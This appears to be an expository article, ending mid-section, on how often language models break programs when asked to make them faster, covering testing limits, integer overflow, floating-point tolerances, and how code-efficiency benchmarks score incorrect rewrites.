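# Correctness loss when language models optimize code for performance

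## What a faster program must keep the same

Code optimization means rewriting a working program to run faster or use less memory while still doing the same job. Programmers have done this by hand for decades, compilers do part of it automatically, and large language models now do it too. *Language Models for Code Optimization* (Gong, Voskanyan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies of this use and describes optimization as improving performance while preserving the original functionality. Fifteen of the studies named the balance between correctness and efficiency as a difficulty.

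A language model can make a program faster but change what it does. Correctness loss is the share of optimized programs that no longer behave like the working original. Any figure for it depends on the check researchers used to compare the two versions.

Requests to optimize code are usually short. In *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits*, Shypula, Madaan and colleagues (2023) gave models the line "Given the program below, improve its performance", followed by the code. The only stated goal is better performance, but whoever asks almost certainly also wants the program to keep the same outputs, errors, side effects (such as the files it writes or the data it changes in memory) and behavior on rare inputs.

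A Python function can remove duplicates from a list by going through the items and keeping each one that is not yet in the result. Because it searches the result again for every item, its running time can grow with the square of the list's length. Using a set, which stores each value once and finds it almost immediately, is far faster. But a Python set does not keep the order of its items, so the output may be in a different order. A set also cannot hold lists, so an input that contains lists used to work but now causes an error. A test on the list 3, 3, 3 reveals neither problem. The change in order affects code that prints the items in order of arrival, but not code that only counts them.

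### Equivalence, and why tests only sample it

Two programs are functionally equivalent if they have the same observable behavior on every permitted input. Observable behavior means results, errors and side effects, but not running time or memory use, which optimization is meant to change. If D is the set of permitted inputs and P(x) is the observable behavior of program P on input x, then P and Q are equivalent on D when P(x) = Q(x) for every x in D. Programming contests publish the limits on their inputs, so D is explicit. For most other code, nobody has written D down, and a reader has to infer it from the documentation and the places that call the function.

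No algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of programs, so in practice people run tests. A test suite is a fixed set of inputs with expected results. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, called this "testing by sampling" and gave the example of a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. The circuit has 2^54 possible inputs, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. On a faster machine that runs a billion checks a second, testing every input takes about four seconds for a function of one 32-bit integer, but about 585 years for a function of two. Functions that accept lists or text have even more possible inputs.

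Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never prove that there are none. In his view, a convincing case for correctness has to take the program's structure into account. Passing a test suite is still evidence that the faster program is equivalent to the original, but the strength of that evidence depends on the inputs tested, and a suite can miss whole classes of critical inputs. The missing inputs are often edge cases, which are permitted but unusual inputs such as an empty list or a negative number.

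Optimized code is easier to test than new code because the original program supplies the expected result for any permitted input. For a new program, the tester must work out each expected result from a specification. Differential fuzzing runs the original and optimized programs on many generated inputs and compares their results. However, this checks the rewrite against what the original does, which is not always what its owner wants. If the original has a bug, an equivalent rewrite has the same bug, and a rewrite that fixes it counts as a mismatch.

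### Compilers and models

A C++ compiler follows the as-if rule, which lets it reorder, merge or drop operations as long as the finished program behaves in a way the source program could have. The compiler applies each transformation only where its analysis of the code shows that the conditions for that transformation hold. Compilers are designed to preserve a program's meaning, although they can have bugs.

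A language model that rewrites a program has no such step, and nothing in the process prevents the new program from behaving differently. The same freedom lets the model replace an entire algorithm or data structure, which compilers can rarely do.

In *Large Language Models for Compiler Optimization*, Cummins, Seeker and colleagues (2023) used a model but left correctness to the compiler. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to choose from the 122 optimization passes of LLVM, a widely used compiler framework, and LLVM then rewrote the code. A poor choice by the model could make the code larger, which they were trying to avoid, but preserving the code's meaning still depended on LLVM.

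As a side task, the model also wrote out the optimized code for 100,000 functions. About 90% of these outputs compiled, and 68% matched the compiler's version character for character. Another 22% compiled but differed in their text. Cummins and colleagues could not say how many of those behaved differently, partly because not all the functions came with inputs to run them on. They did find clear failures. In one, the model miscalculated a constant. In another, it deleted a loop that counts i upward until i × i reaches a given number y. The function returns 2 whenever the loop ends, but the loop never ends when y is the largest 32-bit value, so deleting it is not always safe.

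### Summing the numbers from 1 to n

Shypula and colleagues illustrate the aim of PIE, their dataset of slow and fast C++ programs, with a program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to n. The slow version uses a loop, so its work grows with n. The fast version prints n(n+1)/2 in a fixed number of steps. The formula is algebraically correct for every n from 0 upward, but using it in a program requires more care.

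Suppose n and the running total are signed 32-bit integers, which can hold values up to 2,147,483,647. The loop stays within that range up to n = 65,535, where the total is 2,147,450,880. The formula computes n(n+1) before halving it, and that product exceeds the limit once n reaches 46,341. The formula therefore overflows for 19,195 values of n, from 46,341 to 65,535, for which the loop gives the correct total.

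GNU's *Basics of Integer Overflow* explains that unsigned integers in C wrap around to zero after their largest value, but signed overflow is undefined behavior, so the program may do anything, and it can go wrong even before the overflow happens. In practice the product often wraps around to a negative number, and the table is based on that case.

| n | Loop | Formula | Does the test reveal a difference? |
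|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | 10 | Yes |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 10 | 55 | 55 | No |
| 46,340 | 1,073,720,970 | 1,073,720,970 | No |
| 46,341 | 1,073,767,311 | −1,073,716,337 | Yes |
| 65,535 | 2,147,450,880 | −32,768 | Yes |
| 65,536 | overflows | overflows | No valid reference |

The formula fails on negative inputs for a different reason. When n = −5, the loop never runs, so the total stays 0, but the formula gives (−5 × −4) / 2 = 10.

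The formula would pass a test suite with the inputs 0, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. Adding a negative input would expose a difference between the two versions, unless that input is −1, where both give 0. A very large input such as 100,000 doesn't help, because the original loop also overflows there and gives no valid answer to compare against. Random inputs work if they come from a suitable range. Ten random draws from 1 to 65,535 would miss the formula's overflow only about 3% of the time, while draws from 1 to 1,000 would always miss it.

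The two programs are equivalent if the problem statement restricts n to values from 1 to 10,000, because that excludes the inputs on which they differ. The differences also depend on the programming language. Gong and colleagues give the same example in Python, where integers can grow as large as needed, so the overflow doesn't occur. The programs still differ at −5, and they also differ when n is the decimal number 5.0, because the loop stops with an error and the formula returns 15.0.

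The C++ formula is safe if it returns 0 when n is below 1 and does the multiplication in 64 bits. The compiler Clang takes both precautions when it makes this rewrite on its own. In *When compilers surprise you*, Godbolt (2025) gave Clang a loop that sums the numbers below a given value, and Clang replaced it with a check that the value is positive, followed by a multiplication in 64-bit registers. Godbolt suspects that the odd sequence of instructions is partly there to avoid overflow. GCC, another common compiler, kept the loop. A programmer who uses Clang may therefore gain nothing by writing the formula by hand, and may introduce two bugs.

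### Why floating-point results need a tolerance

With integers, we can require a faster program to produce identical outputs. But floating-point numbers, the format in which computers store most fractions, have a limited number of digits, and the machine rounds after each operation, so the order of additions can affect the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

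Fast code often reorders additions, for instance by splitting a long sum into eight subtotals that the processor computes in parallel. In *When SIMD Fails* (2025), Godbolt shows GCC doing this to a sum of integers. For floating-point numbers, GCC adds the items one by one in source-code order unless the programmer allows regrouping. The developers of the parallel programming language Futhark (2024) similarly disabled closed-form simplifications for floating-point arithmetic.

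Researchers who test optimized numerical code usually accept more than that. Much of this work concerns GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. Demanding exact equality there would reject valid optimizations that merely reorder the arithmetic, as *Understanding the Impact of Tolerance Threshold in Automated GPU Kernel Optimization* (2026) points out, so benchmarks accept outputs that are close enough. *MKEvolve* (2026) gives the usual rule, which every number in the output has to satisfy:

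|output − reference| ≤ atol + rtol × |reference|

Here atol is an absolute allowance and rtol a relative one. With both at 0.001, a reference value of 1,000 permits an error of 1.001. A reference value of 0.001 permits an error slightly larger than 0.001, so a program that returned zero there would pass.

Nobody has found a single numerical tolerance that suits all code. KernelBench, a benchmark of GPU kernels, uses a default of 0.0001. This is too strict for valid code that adds numbers in a different order, according to *KernelBench-Verified* (2026), which uses 0.001 instead. The rounding error of a parallel sum in single precision grows roughly with the square root of the number of items, so sums of many items are the first to fail the stricter test.

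Loose tolerances have let real faults pass tests. *Beyond atol and rtol* (2026) describes a test in vLLM, an open-source system for running language models, that set both tolerances to 0.5 for most of its cases. The fix lowered them to between 0.005 and 0.01, and a second fault in the same code remained until a later release. The right tolerance also depends on the data. For one common operation, correct implementations needed a tolerance of 0.00625 on ordinary random inputs and 20 times that, 0.125, on nearly degenerate ones.

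Even a sensible tolerance is a poor guide to how the error will affect later computation. *Understanding the Impact of Tolerance Threshold in Automated GPU Kernel Optimization* reports an optimized kernel that passed its test but, when used in an image classifier, changed the label of one picture from sea lion to weasel. Such changes occurred in many of the evaluations but usually affected few inputs. For numerical code, "correct" means correct to within a stated tolerance, so a correctness figure is hard to interpret without that tolerance.

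### The basic measures

Most studies report some version of four measures, which Shypula and colleagues define as follows.

Speedup is the old running time divided by the new one. A program that took ten seconds and now takes five has a speedup of 2×, and a value below 1× means the rewrite is slower.

Percent correct is the share of optimized programs that pass every test. Other studies call it pass@1 when the model gives one answer per task. Shypula and colleagues describe it as the share of programs functionally equivalent to the original, but they check equivalence with a test suite, which has a median of 104 tests per problem in their evaluation set. Measured this way, correctness loss is 100% minus percent correct.

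Percent optimized is the share of programs that are both correct and at least 10% faster. If a model rewrites 100 programs, 80 pass their tests, and 30 of those 80 are at least 10% faster, then percent correct is 80% and percent optimized is 30%. Both measures are needed because a model that returned every program unchanged would score 100% on percent correct and 0% on percent optimized.

Best@k draws k answers for each task and keeps the fastest one that passes the tests, which raises percent correct a good deal. If each answer independently had a 50% chance of being right, at least one of eight would be right 99.6% of the time. Real errors are not independent, so the gain is smaller, but Best@8 is still a poor measure of how often a single answer is broken. Best@k also selects answers using the same tests that score them. If the tests for the summing program stop at n = 1,000, the loop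 and the unsafe formula both pass, and Best@k keeps the formula because it is faster.

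## How efficiency benchmarks score a program that is wrong

Running time means little if a program does the wrong thing, so a benchmark that averages speed over many programs needs a rule for failures. Its designers can leave failures out, score them as zero, or score them as if the model had changed nothing. Depending on the rule, a model that breaks four programs out of ten can score as well as or better than one that leaves those four untouched.

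### Formulas for a failed optimization

For PIE, Shypula and colleagues average the speedups over the whole test set, using this rule for each program:

speedup = old time / new time if the new program is correct and faster, otherwise 1

A program that fails even one test counts as a 1.0× speedup, and so does a correct program that runs slower than the original, because the original is still available and its speedup over itself is 1.

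Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-FFICIENCY*, apply a similar rule to whole codebases. Each of their 498 tasks comes from a Python project, such as numpy or pandas, in which an expert had already made a slow operation faster. They divide the model's speedup by the expert's, so a model that reaches 1.2× where the expert reached 5× scores 0.24. An empty patch, or a patch that fails the project's tests, gets this score:

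score = max(1 / expert speedup, 0.001)

An unchanged codebase has a speedup of 1, so a broken patch's score, 1 divided by the expert's speedup, is the same as the score for doing nothing. The floor of 0.001 matters only if the expert made the code more than 1,000 times faster. A broken patch can therefore score higher than a correct one that slows the code down. If the expert's speedup is 5×, a broken patch scores 0.2, while a correct patch that slows the code to 0.8× its original speed scores 0.16.

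PerfCodeBench has 1,854 tasks, each with a slow baseline program and a faster reference program. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PerfCodeBench*, give a correct program credit for the share of the gap it closes:

credit = (baseline time − model time) / (baseline time − reference time), limited to the range 0 to 1

If the baseline takes 10 seconds, the reference takes 2 and the model's program takes 4, the credit is 0.75, because the program closes 6 seconds of the 8-second gap between the baseline and the reference. A wrong program gets 0, as does an unchanged program, which closes none of the gap.

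The averages that Jing and colleagues publish do not seem to follow this formula. The model Kimi K2.6 was correct on 3.94% of tasks. If every failure earned 0 and every success at most 1, its average credit could not exceed 3.94%. The published figure is 62.14%, so it must leave out most of the failures. GPT-5.4 was correct on 71.25% of tasks, but its published average was only slightly higher, at 66.27%.

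### Ten programs, four of them broken

Suppose a model optimizes ten programs. Six are correct and run five times faster, and the other four are broken. PIE counts each broken program as a 1× speedup, so the average speedup is (6 × 5 + 4 × 1) / 10 = 3.4×. Averaging only the correct programs gives 5×.

A more careful model might produce the same six speedups but return the other four programs unchanged. The table compares the two models, assuming an expert would have reached 5× on every program. SWE-fficiency combines its task scores with a harmonic mean (the number of tasks divided by the sum of 1/score), so low scores weigh heavily.

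| Measure | Four broken | Four unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| PIE, average speedup | 3.4× | 3.4× |
| Average speedup, correct programs only | 5× | 3.4× |
| SWE-fficiency, harmonic mean | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| PerfCodeBench formula, all programs | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| PerfCodeBench formula, correct programs only | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Percent correct | 60% | 100% |

Under the rules of PIE and SWE-fficiency, a broken program scores no lower than one left unchanged. The same is true of PerfCodeBench's formula when averaged over every task. Averaging over only the correct programs is worse, because it rewards the model that broke four programs. Percent correct is the only measure in the table that favors the careful model.

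PIE scores an incorrect rewrite as a 1× speedup, the same as leaving the program unchanged. If a rewrite has probability p of being correct with speedup s > 1, its expected score is therefore 1 + p(s − 1), which is above 1 for any p above zero. For example, a rewrite with a 10% chance of a correct 5× speedup and a 90% chance of breaking the program has an expected score of 1.4×.

Scoring a broken program as if it were unchanged is realistic only if tests catch every fault and restoring the original takes no time or effort. If the tests miss a fault, the broken program replaces the working one and keeps producing wrong results until somebody notices. If one such failure does ten times as much harm as a successful speedup does good, a rewrite is worth accepting only if its chance of being correct is above 10/11, or about 91%.

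Shypula et al., Ma et al. and Jing et al. all report the share of correct programs or failed patches separately. Readers need that figure to find the correctness loss because they can't work it out from the headline speed score.

### Benchmarks that start from a description

Several well-known efficiency benchmarks give the model a problem description instead of a program. A failure on these benchmarks is not, strictly speaking, correctness loss, because there was no working program to begin with. However, these benchmarks still need a rule for scoring wrong programs, and researchers have since reused some of their tasks to test optimization.

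*EffiBench* (Huang, Qing and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,000 problems from LeetCode, a programming practice website, each with a highly rated human solution. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote a test generator for each problem, and the benchmark uses 100 generated tests per problem. It measures time and memory only for programs that pass every test, so its efficiency figures exclude wrong programs.

By those figures, StarCoder2-15B was the most efficient of the 35 open models. Its programs took 2.59 times as long as the human solutions on average, compared with 3.12 times for GPT-4's. But StarCoder2-15B solved only 0.7% of the problems, or about seven, while GPT-4 solved 50.8%. Huang and colleagues explain that weak models solve only the simple problems, where efficient code is easier to write.

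To reduce this effect, they compared seven closed models on the 210 problems that all seven had solved. The results weaken their observation that a newer version of GPT-3.5-turbo wrote slower code than an older one. Over all the problems each version solved, the newer version's code took 3.40 times the human running time and the older version's took 3.18 times, but the newer version solved more problems. On the shared problems, the figures were 3.07 and 3.10, so the apparent decline probably came from harder problems that only the newer version could solve. The open models had too few solved problems in common for the same comparison.

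In *Green Code or Costly Code?*, Emami, Weigell and colleagues (2026) found defects in the generated tests for 122 of the 1,000 problems. Some tests required a particular order where any order was acceptable, some had wrong expected values, and some were empty. A correct program could therefore fail, so the pass rates from the original tests may be inaccurate. Emami and colleagues repaired the tests before using them.

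They then ran 11 open models in four configurations each and measured the energy that the optimized programs used. The programs used less energy than the human solutions in only six of the 44 combinations. In three of those six, the maximum length of the model's answers had been halved, and the model solved fewer than 13% of the problems. For one model, Nemotron-Cascade, the shorter limit cut the share of solved problems from 43.2% to 4.8%. The few correct programs probably solved easier problems, which may be why their measured energy use was so low.

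Mercury, another benchmark built from LeetCode problems, includes wrong programs in its score. Du, Luu and colleagues (2024), in *Mercury*, had GPT-4 draft a test generator for each of 256 tasks, submitted 24 of its tests to LeetCode's own judge, and corrected the generator by hand until the judge accepted them all. They also removed tasks with more than one valid answer, which avoids the ordering problem found in EffiBench. Their score, called Beyond, places each program between the slowest and fastest human solutions collected for the task:

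score = (slowest time − program's time) / (slowest time − fastest time), limited to the range 0 to 1

Du and colleagues score a program by where its runtime falls between those of the fastest and slowest human solutions. If the human solutions take between 100 and 500 milliseconds, a program that takes 200 scores 0.75. They treat a program that fails any test as infinitely slow, so it scores 0, the same as a correct program that is as slow as the slowest human solution.

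Scoring failures as zero keeps them in the average but combines correctness and speed in one number. DeepSeek-Coder-33B had a higher Beyond score than CodeLlama-34B (48.5% against 42.4%) because more of its programs were correct (67.0% against 57.9%). Dividing each Beyond score by the share of correct programs gives the average for the correct programs alone, which is 72% for DeepSeek-Coder and 73% for CodeLlama. Du and colleagues also publish the pass rate, so readers can make this calculation.

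Experts wrote the reference solutions and test generators for the 142 problems in ENAMEL, the benchmark from *How Efficient is LLM-Generated Code?* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024). Its measure, eff@1, uses the slowest run at each of several levels of input difficulty and takes a weighted average over the levels, as *LLM4EFFI* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains. A score of 1 means the program is as fast as the expert's solution. A wrong program scores 0, so a low eff@1, like a low Beyond score, can mean slow code, wrong code or both.

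EvalPerf (2024) takes 118 tasks from two older sets of short Python problems and adds inputs large enough to expose slow code. It compares each program with reference solutions grouped by speed. Suppose 100 reference solutions fall into four levels, with 10, 60, 20 and 10 solutions from slowest to fastest. A program that matches the third level scores 90%, because 90 of the solutions are no faster. A normalized version, DPSnorm, counts levels instead of solutions and gives 75%. Only programs that pass the correctness tests are scored for speed, so a high score may describe only a small share of a model's answers.

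Newer suites cover more languages but have not settled how to score a wrong program. EffiBench-X (2025) covers six languages, and *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code quality, notes that models trail human experts by more in Java, C++ and Go than in Python, Ruby and JavaScript. The *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026) still uses Mercury, giving a Beyond score for a new family of models.

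### Correctness, speed and energy on the same tasks

*When Faster Isn't Greener* (Coignion, Quinton and Rouvoy, ASE 2025) compared eight optimization methods on EvalPerf's 118 tasks. It used five open models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, including Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. All five are small and old by 2026 standards.

With most of the methods, a model first wrote a program and then tried to optimize it in four rounds. Five methods produced one program at a time. The simplest just asked the model to optimize the program. Two others asked the model to reason first, either at length (chain of thought) or in very short notes (chain of draft). The last two gave the model feedback on its program, either from the model itself or from running the code.

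The other three methods each produced batches of programs and kept the best one. Simple10 made the plain request ten times. LLM4EFFI planned efficient algorithms before writing any code, then used the later rounds to repair programs that failed. Evolution of Heuristics varied and recombined ideas for solutions, and kept only programs that passed.

The table gives the averages over all five models after the fourth round. The speed and energy columns cover only correct programs.

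| Method | Final results that pass | Change in DPSnorm, points | Energy saved per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 61.0% | +1.8 | 9% |
| Chain of thought | 53.9% | +0.7 | 19% |
| Chain of draft | 63.4% | +1.7 | 18% |
| Model's own feedback | 44.4% | −3.1 | 15% |
| Feedback from running the code | 70.3% | +1.0 | 12% |
| Simple10 | 60.4% | +8.0 | 13% |
| LLM4EFFI | 90.1% | +7.5 | 21% |
| Evolution of Heuristics | 91.4% | +13.2 | 21% |

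Judged by speed alone, Simple10 did slightly better than LLM4EFFI, with a final DPSnorm score of 85.0 compared with 84.5. But about 40% of Simple10's final results were wrong, compared with 10% of LLM4EFFI's. If wrong results counted as zero, as they do in Mercury, the scores would fall to roughly 51 for Simple10 and 76 for LLM4EFFI.

Some of the starting programs were already wrong, so the pass rates do not directly measure correctness loss, and their trend is more informative. With the plain request, the share of correct programs fell from 66.8% after the second round to 61.0% after the fourth, so the later rounds broke more programs than they repaired. Correctness fell over the rounds for every method except LLM4EFFI and Evolution of Heuristics. It fell even when the model got feedback from running the code, including test failures to fix.

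Coignion and colleagues also changed an existing measure in a way that hides failures. Efficient@1, from a 2025 benchmark called COFFE, is the chance that an answer is more efficient than the baseline, with wrong answers counted as not more efficient. Coignion's version leaves out wrong answers to focus on successful optimizations. The plain request scored 73% on this version, but only 61% of its answers were correct, so about 45% of all its answers were both correct and more efficient.

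The energy results have a similar gap. Coignion and colleagues calculated how many times a program must run before it saves the energy spent on optimizing it:

break-even runs = energy used to optimize / (old energy per run − new energy per run)

The average number of runs needed to recover the energy spent on optimization ranged from about 64,000 for chain of draft to 382,000 for the model's own feedback. One very wasteful program, whose energy use fell from 318 joules per run to 2.6, needed only 74 runs. A program that uses more energy after optimization never breaks even, and the averages exclude such programs as well as incorrect ones. Counting the energy spent on failed attempts would raise the number of runs needed to break even.

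## Experiments that ask for a faster version of a short program

In PIE, the model starts from a working program, so every wrong answer is a correctness loss in the strict sense. Shypula and colleagues built the dataset from CodeNet, a collection of programming contest submissions. For each programmer and problem, they paired an earlier accepted C++ solution with a later one whenever the later one ran more than 10% faster. This gave them 77,967 training pairs and 978 test pairs.

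No problem appears in both the training and test sets, so a model can't repeat a solution from its training pairs. But the 978 test pairs come from only 41 problems, as *MaxCode* (2026) also notes. Each problem has about 24 pairs on average, and the same mistake about a problem may break all of them, so the results are less certain than they would be with 978 independent pairs.

The human solutions in PIE are all correct because Shypula and colleagues kept only correct ones. CodeNet holds 197,921 submissions for the 41 test problems, and its judges accepted 60% of them and rejected the rest as wrong or too slow.

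### Tests and simulated timing

CodeNet supplies about four tests per problem. Shypula and colleagues added tests that a language model had generated for AlphaCode, an earlier system for contest programming, bringing the median to 104 tests per problem in the test set. They left out tests that ran for more than two minutes. These tests probably had the largest inputs, which are the most likely to expose an overflow or an array that is too small.

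Running times on an ordinary computer vary with whatever else the machine is doing. To measure this variation, Shypula and colleagues timed 500 pairs of identical programs. The speedup should have been 1×, but it averaged 1.12×, and in the top 5% of pairs it was 1.91×. Since PIE counts a program as optimized once it is 10% faster, noise alone could have made unchanged programs count as optimized. The researchers therefore ran every program in gem5, a processor simulator that gives the same time on every run.

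Simulated speedups are close to real ones. *A Problem-Oriented Perspective and Anchor Verification for Code Optimization* (Ye, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports an average speedup of 6.1× for 20 pairs from the test set timed on a physical server, compared with 6.9× in the gem5 simulator.

### Correctness under a stronger push for speed

Shypula and colleagues tested several ways to get faster programs from the same models. Besides the plain instruction, they tried adding two random examples of slow and fast programs, asking the model to describe a strategy before writing code, and adding the four training examples most similar to the program at hand. They also fine-tuned some models, training them further on PIE's pairs. The GPT models are the June 2023 versions, and every figure in the table is based on one answer per program.

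| Model and method | Percent correct | Percent optimized | Average speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain instruction | 93.25% | 8.49% | 1.15× |
| GPT-4, random examples | 82.82% | 18.92% | 1.25× |
| GPT-4, step-by-step reasoning | 63.09% | 26.99% | 1.32× |
| GPT-4, similar examples | 79.35% | 51.02% | 2.53× |
| GPT-3.5, plain instruction | 80.67% | 16.26% | 1.20× |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on the best pairs | 59.10% | 38.55% | 2.70× |
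| CodeLlama 13B, fine-tuned on all pairs | 55.42% | 12.78% | 1.52× |
| CodeLlama 13B, fine-tuned to aim for top speed | 38.55% | 32.00% | 2.95× |

With the plain instruction, GPT-4 broke few programs but also sped up few. About 85% of its answers were correct but ran less than 10% faster than the original, so its high correctness score came mostly from changes that achieved little. Step-by-step reasoning raised the number of optimized programs from 83 to 264, but also the number of broken ones from 66 to 361.

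GPT-4 optimized more programs and broke fewer when given similar examples than when prompted to reason step by step. With the examples, it optimized 499 programs and broke 202. So even in these 2023 results, larger gains in speed did not always come with more broken programs.

Fine-tuning results show more directly that aiming for speed can reduce correctness. For one version of CodeLlama 13B, Shypula and colleagues labeled each fast program in the training data with a score from 1 to 10, based on how its speed ranked among all solutions to the same problem. At test time they asked the model for a program with a score of 10. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on all the pairs of slow and fast programs, the average speedup nearly doubled, but the percentage of correct programs fell by 17 points.

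Their explanation is that requesting the top score leaves the model fewer optimizations to choose from. When they drew six answers per program, mixing requests for scores of 10, 9 and 8 out of 10 produced a correct answer for more programs than requesting 10 every time. This result fits their explanation, but mixing requests also makes the six answers more varied, which by itself raises the chance that one of them is correct.

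The choice of training pairs also affected the results. Shypula and colleagues selected 4,085 pairs with the largest speedups, at most four per problem. When trained on these instead of all the pairs, CodeLlama 13B was correct on 70.55% of programs, with a slightly lower speedup of 1.43×. For the smaller CodeLlama 7B, correctness rose from 55.21% to 76.38% and speedup rose from 1.31× to 1.40×.

The researchers then added 1,485 training pairs for GPT-3.5 that the model had helped write. They describe the result as a trade-off in which the model tries newer strategies but makes more mistakes. Their best-of-eight results fit this description, with percent correct falling by 0.3 points. With a single answer, however, percent correct rose from 59.10% to 61.55%, and the speedup rose from 2.70× to 3.02×.

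### Obvious failures and hidden ones

Shypula and colleagues examined the answers where this last version of GPT-3.5 failed to optimize the program. About 70% of these answers were broken, and the rest were correct but not fast enough. Of the broken programs, 18% did not compile and 39% failed at least 95% of their tests. Almost any test would catch these. About 10% of the broken programs failed no more than a quarter of their tests, so these could easily have passed a small test suite.

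The full suite may also have missed some faults. In a random sample of 120 rewrites by the same model, ten ran faster because they used smaller arrays. A smaller array is harmless if it still holds the largest permitted input; otherwise the program fails on large inputs. Shypula and colleagues say these cases suggest that the tests may not cover everything. If so, PIE's figures understate correctness loss.

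Longer programs were somewhat less likely to stay correct (a correlation of −0.26), while length had little effect on speedup (−0.11). The test programs were all short, with a median length of 362 tokens (the word fragments and symbols that a language model reads).

### The "optimization tax"

A model that tries to speed up a working program always risks breaking it, a conflict between speed and correctness that Ye and colleagues call the "optimization tax." They reran GPT-4 on PIE's test set with the same model version and plain instruction that Shypula and colleagues had used, and 75.28% of its answers were correct, 18 points lower than in the earlier study. With step-by-step reasoning, 48.65% were correct, 14 points lower than in the earlier study. The reason for these gaps is unclear. Step-by-step reasoning lowered correctness by similar amounts in both studies, 27 points in Ye and colleagues'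 and 30 in Shypula and colleagues', so the direction of the effect is better established than any single percentage.

Two newer models did better on both correctness and speed. When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-4o was correct on 56.48% of programs with an average speedup of 2.42×, and DeepSeek-V3 was correct on 58.93% with an average speedup of 2.78×. GPT-4's speedup with the same prompt was 1.37×. Both newer models date from 2024, and models have changed a great deal since then.

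Ye and colleagues also changed the training data. PIE pairs two versions of a program by the same programmer, who usually keeps the same basic approach and improves its details. To build what they call problem-oriented data, Ye and colleagues sorted all programmers' accepted solutions to a problem by running time and paired slow ones with fast ones, so the two programs in a pair may come from different people and use entirely different algorithms. They kept the number of pairs per problem the same as in PIE and chose the pairs with the largest speedups.

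The table compares models that they fine-tuned on each kind of data, again with one answer per program.

| Model | Correct, PIE's pairs | Correct, problem-oriented pairs | Speedup, PIE's pairs | Speedup, problem-oriented pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 13B | 47.45% | 44.26% | 1.73× | 3.23× |
| DeepSeekCoder 7B | 41.27% | 45.71% | 2.29× | 4.31× |
| DeepSeekCoder 33B | 50.49% | 50.64% | 2.77× | 4.57× |
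| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 41.21% | 56.26% | 2.80× | 4.73× |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 46.52% | 61.55% | 2.95× | 5.22× |

Speed improved greatly, but only CodeLlama 13B lost any correctness, about three points, while both Qwen models gained 15 points. The trade-off therefore depends on the model and its training data, and better training data can improve both speed and correctness.

Two further experiments with Qwen2.5-Coder 7B help explain the gain. In the first, Ye and colleagues chose the problem-oriented pairs at random instead of by speedup. The model still produced correct code for 53.23% of programs, compared with 41.21% after training on PIE's pairs, so most of the improvement came from combining different people's solutions.

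In the second, they trained one model on the pairs whose two programs differed most in structure and another on the pairs that differed least. The model trained on the larger rewrites was correct more often (50.43% against 42.43%), and its programs had a greater speedup (4.48× against 3.75×). This suggests that larger changes need not break more programs, at least when a model has trained on good examples of them.

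Even so, the best of these models broke 38% of the programs. Nearly all of its correct answers (96%) were at least 10% faster, so it could optimize many more programs only by breaking fewer. Ye and colleagues later developed a checking method, called anchor verification, to reduce the number of broken programs. GPT-4 with the plain instruction kept more programs correct than any of the fine-tuned models, but it optimized only 12.37% of the programs.

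Some of the correctness loss has little to do with making programs faster. Ye and colleagues looked at 100 optimized programs that failed their tests and found that 31 had the right logic but the wrong input or output format, which they could fix by hand. Another 16 did not compile, and 53 produced wrong results.

The programming language also has a large effect on correctness. When Ye and colleagues repeated the training experiment with Python programs from CodeNet, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B was correct on 76.04% of programs after training on same-programmer pairs and on 89.27% after training on problem-oriented ones. The two other models they tested improved as well. A loss measured on C++ contest programs therefore can't be applied to Python, even for the same model and method.

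### Python programs with different kinds of help

*NoFunEval* (Singhal, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) uses 113 slow programs from an earlier Python version of PIE. Each program solves a different problem, so one misunderstood problem can't affect dozens of results. All 113 passed their tests at the start, but the correctness check was weaker than PIE's because a problem needed only two tests to qualify.

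Singhal and colleagues gave each model four kinds of prompt: a plain request, a request with one worked example, the same example with its reasoning written out, and a request with hints. People wrote separate hints for each program, naming, for instance, a useful library or the part of the code to change. The figures are averages over 20 answers per program, so they show what to expect from one answer.

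| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | DeepSeekCoder 33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 69.2% correct, 1.30× | 67.8% correct, 1.30× | 64.4% correct, 1.55× |
| One example | 79.5% correct, 1.30× | 69.3% correct, 1.84× | 69.1% correct, 1.57× |
| Example with reasoning | 67.6% correct, 1.58× | 66.0% correct, 2.29× | 53.4% correct, 1.61× |
| Hints | 48.0% correct, 1.77× | 59.2% correct, 2.38× | 63.8% correct, 2.27× |

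GPT-4 broke between 31% and 41% of the working programs, depending on the prompt. The hints gave all three models their largest speedups, but compared with the plain request, they lowered GPT-3.5's correctness by 21 points and DeepSeekCoder's by less than one. A single example in the prompt made GPT-4's programs faster and slightly more likely to be correct.

Singhal and colleagues published these correctness figures for eight of the 27 models they tested. They chose those eight to illustrate the loss, so the figures don't describe a typical model. All eight wrote fewer correct programs when given the example with reasoning than when given the plain request. A length limit may explain part of the difference. The reasoning and the program together had to fit into 1,500 tokens, while a program without reasoning could use 1,200, so some programs may have been cut short.

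### Training on execution traces

If models break programs because they lack information about what the code does when it runs, providing that information might help. Di Menna, Traini and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Investigating Execution-Aware Language Models for Code Optimization*. They used CodeT5+, a model with 220 million parameters, which is much smaller than the others in these experiments. They recorded how often each line of a program ran, which lines ran at all, which branches the program took, and the final values of its variables.

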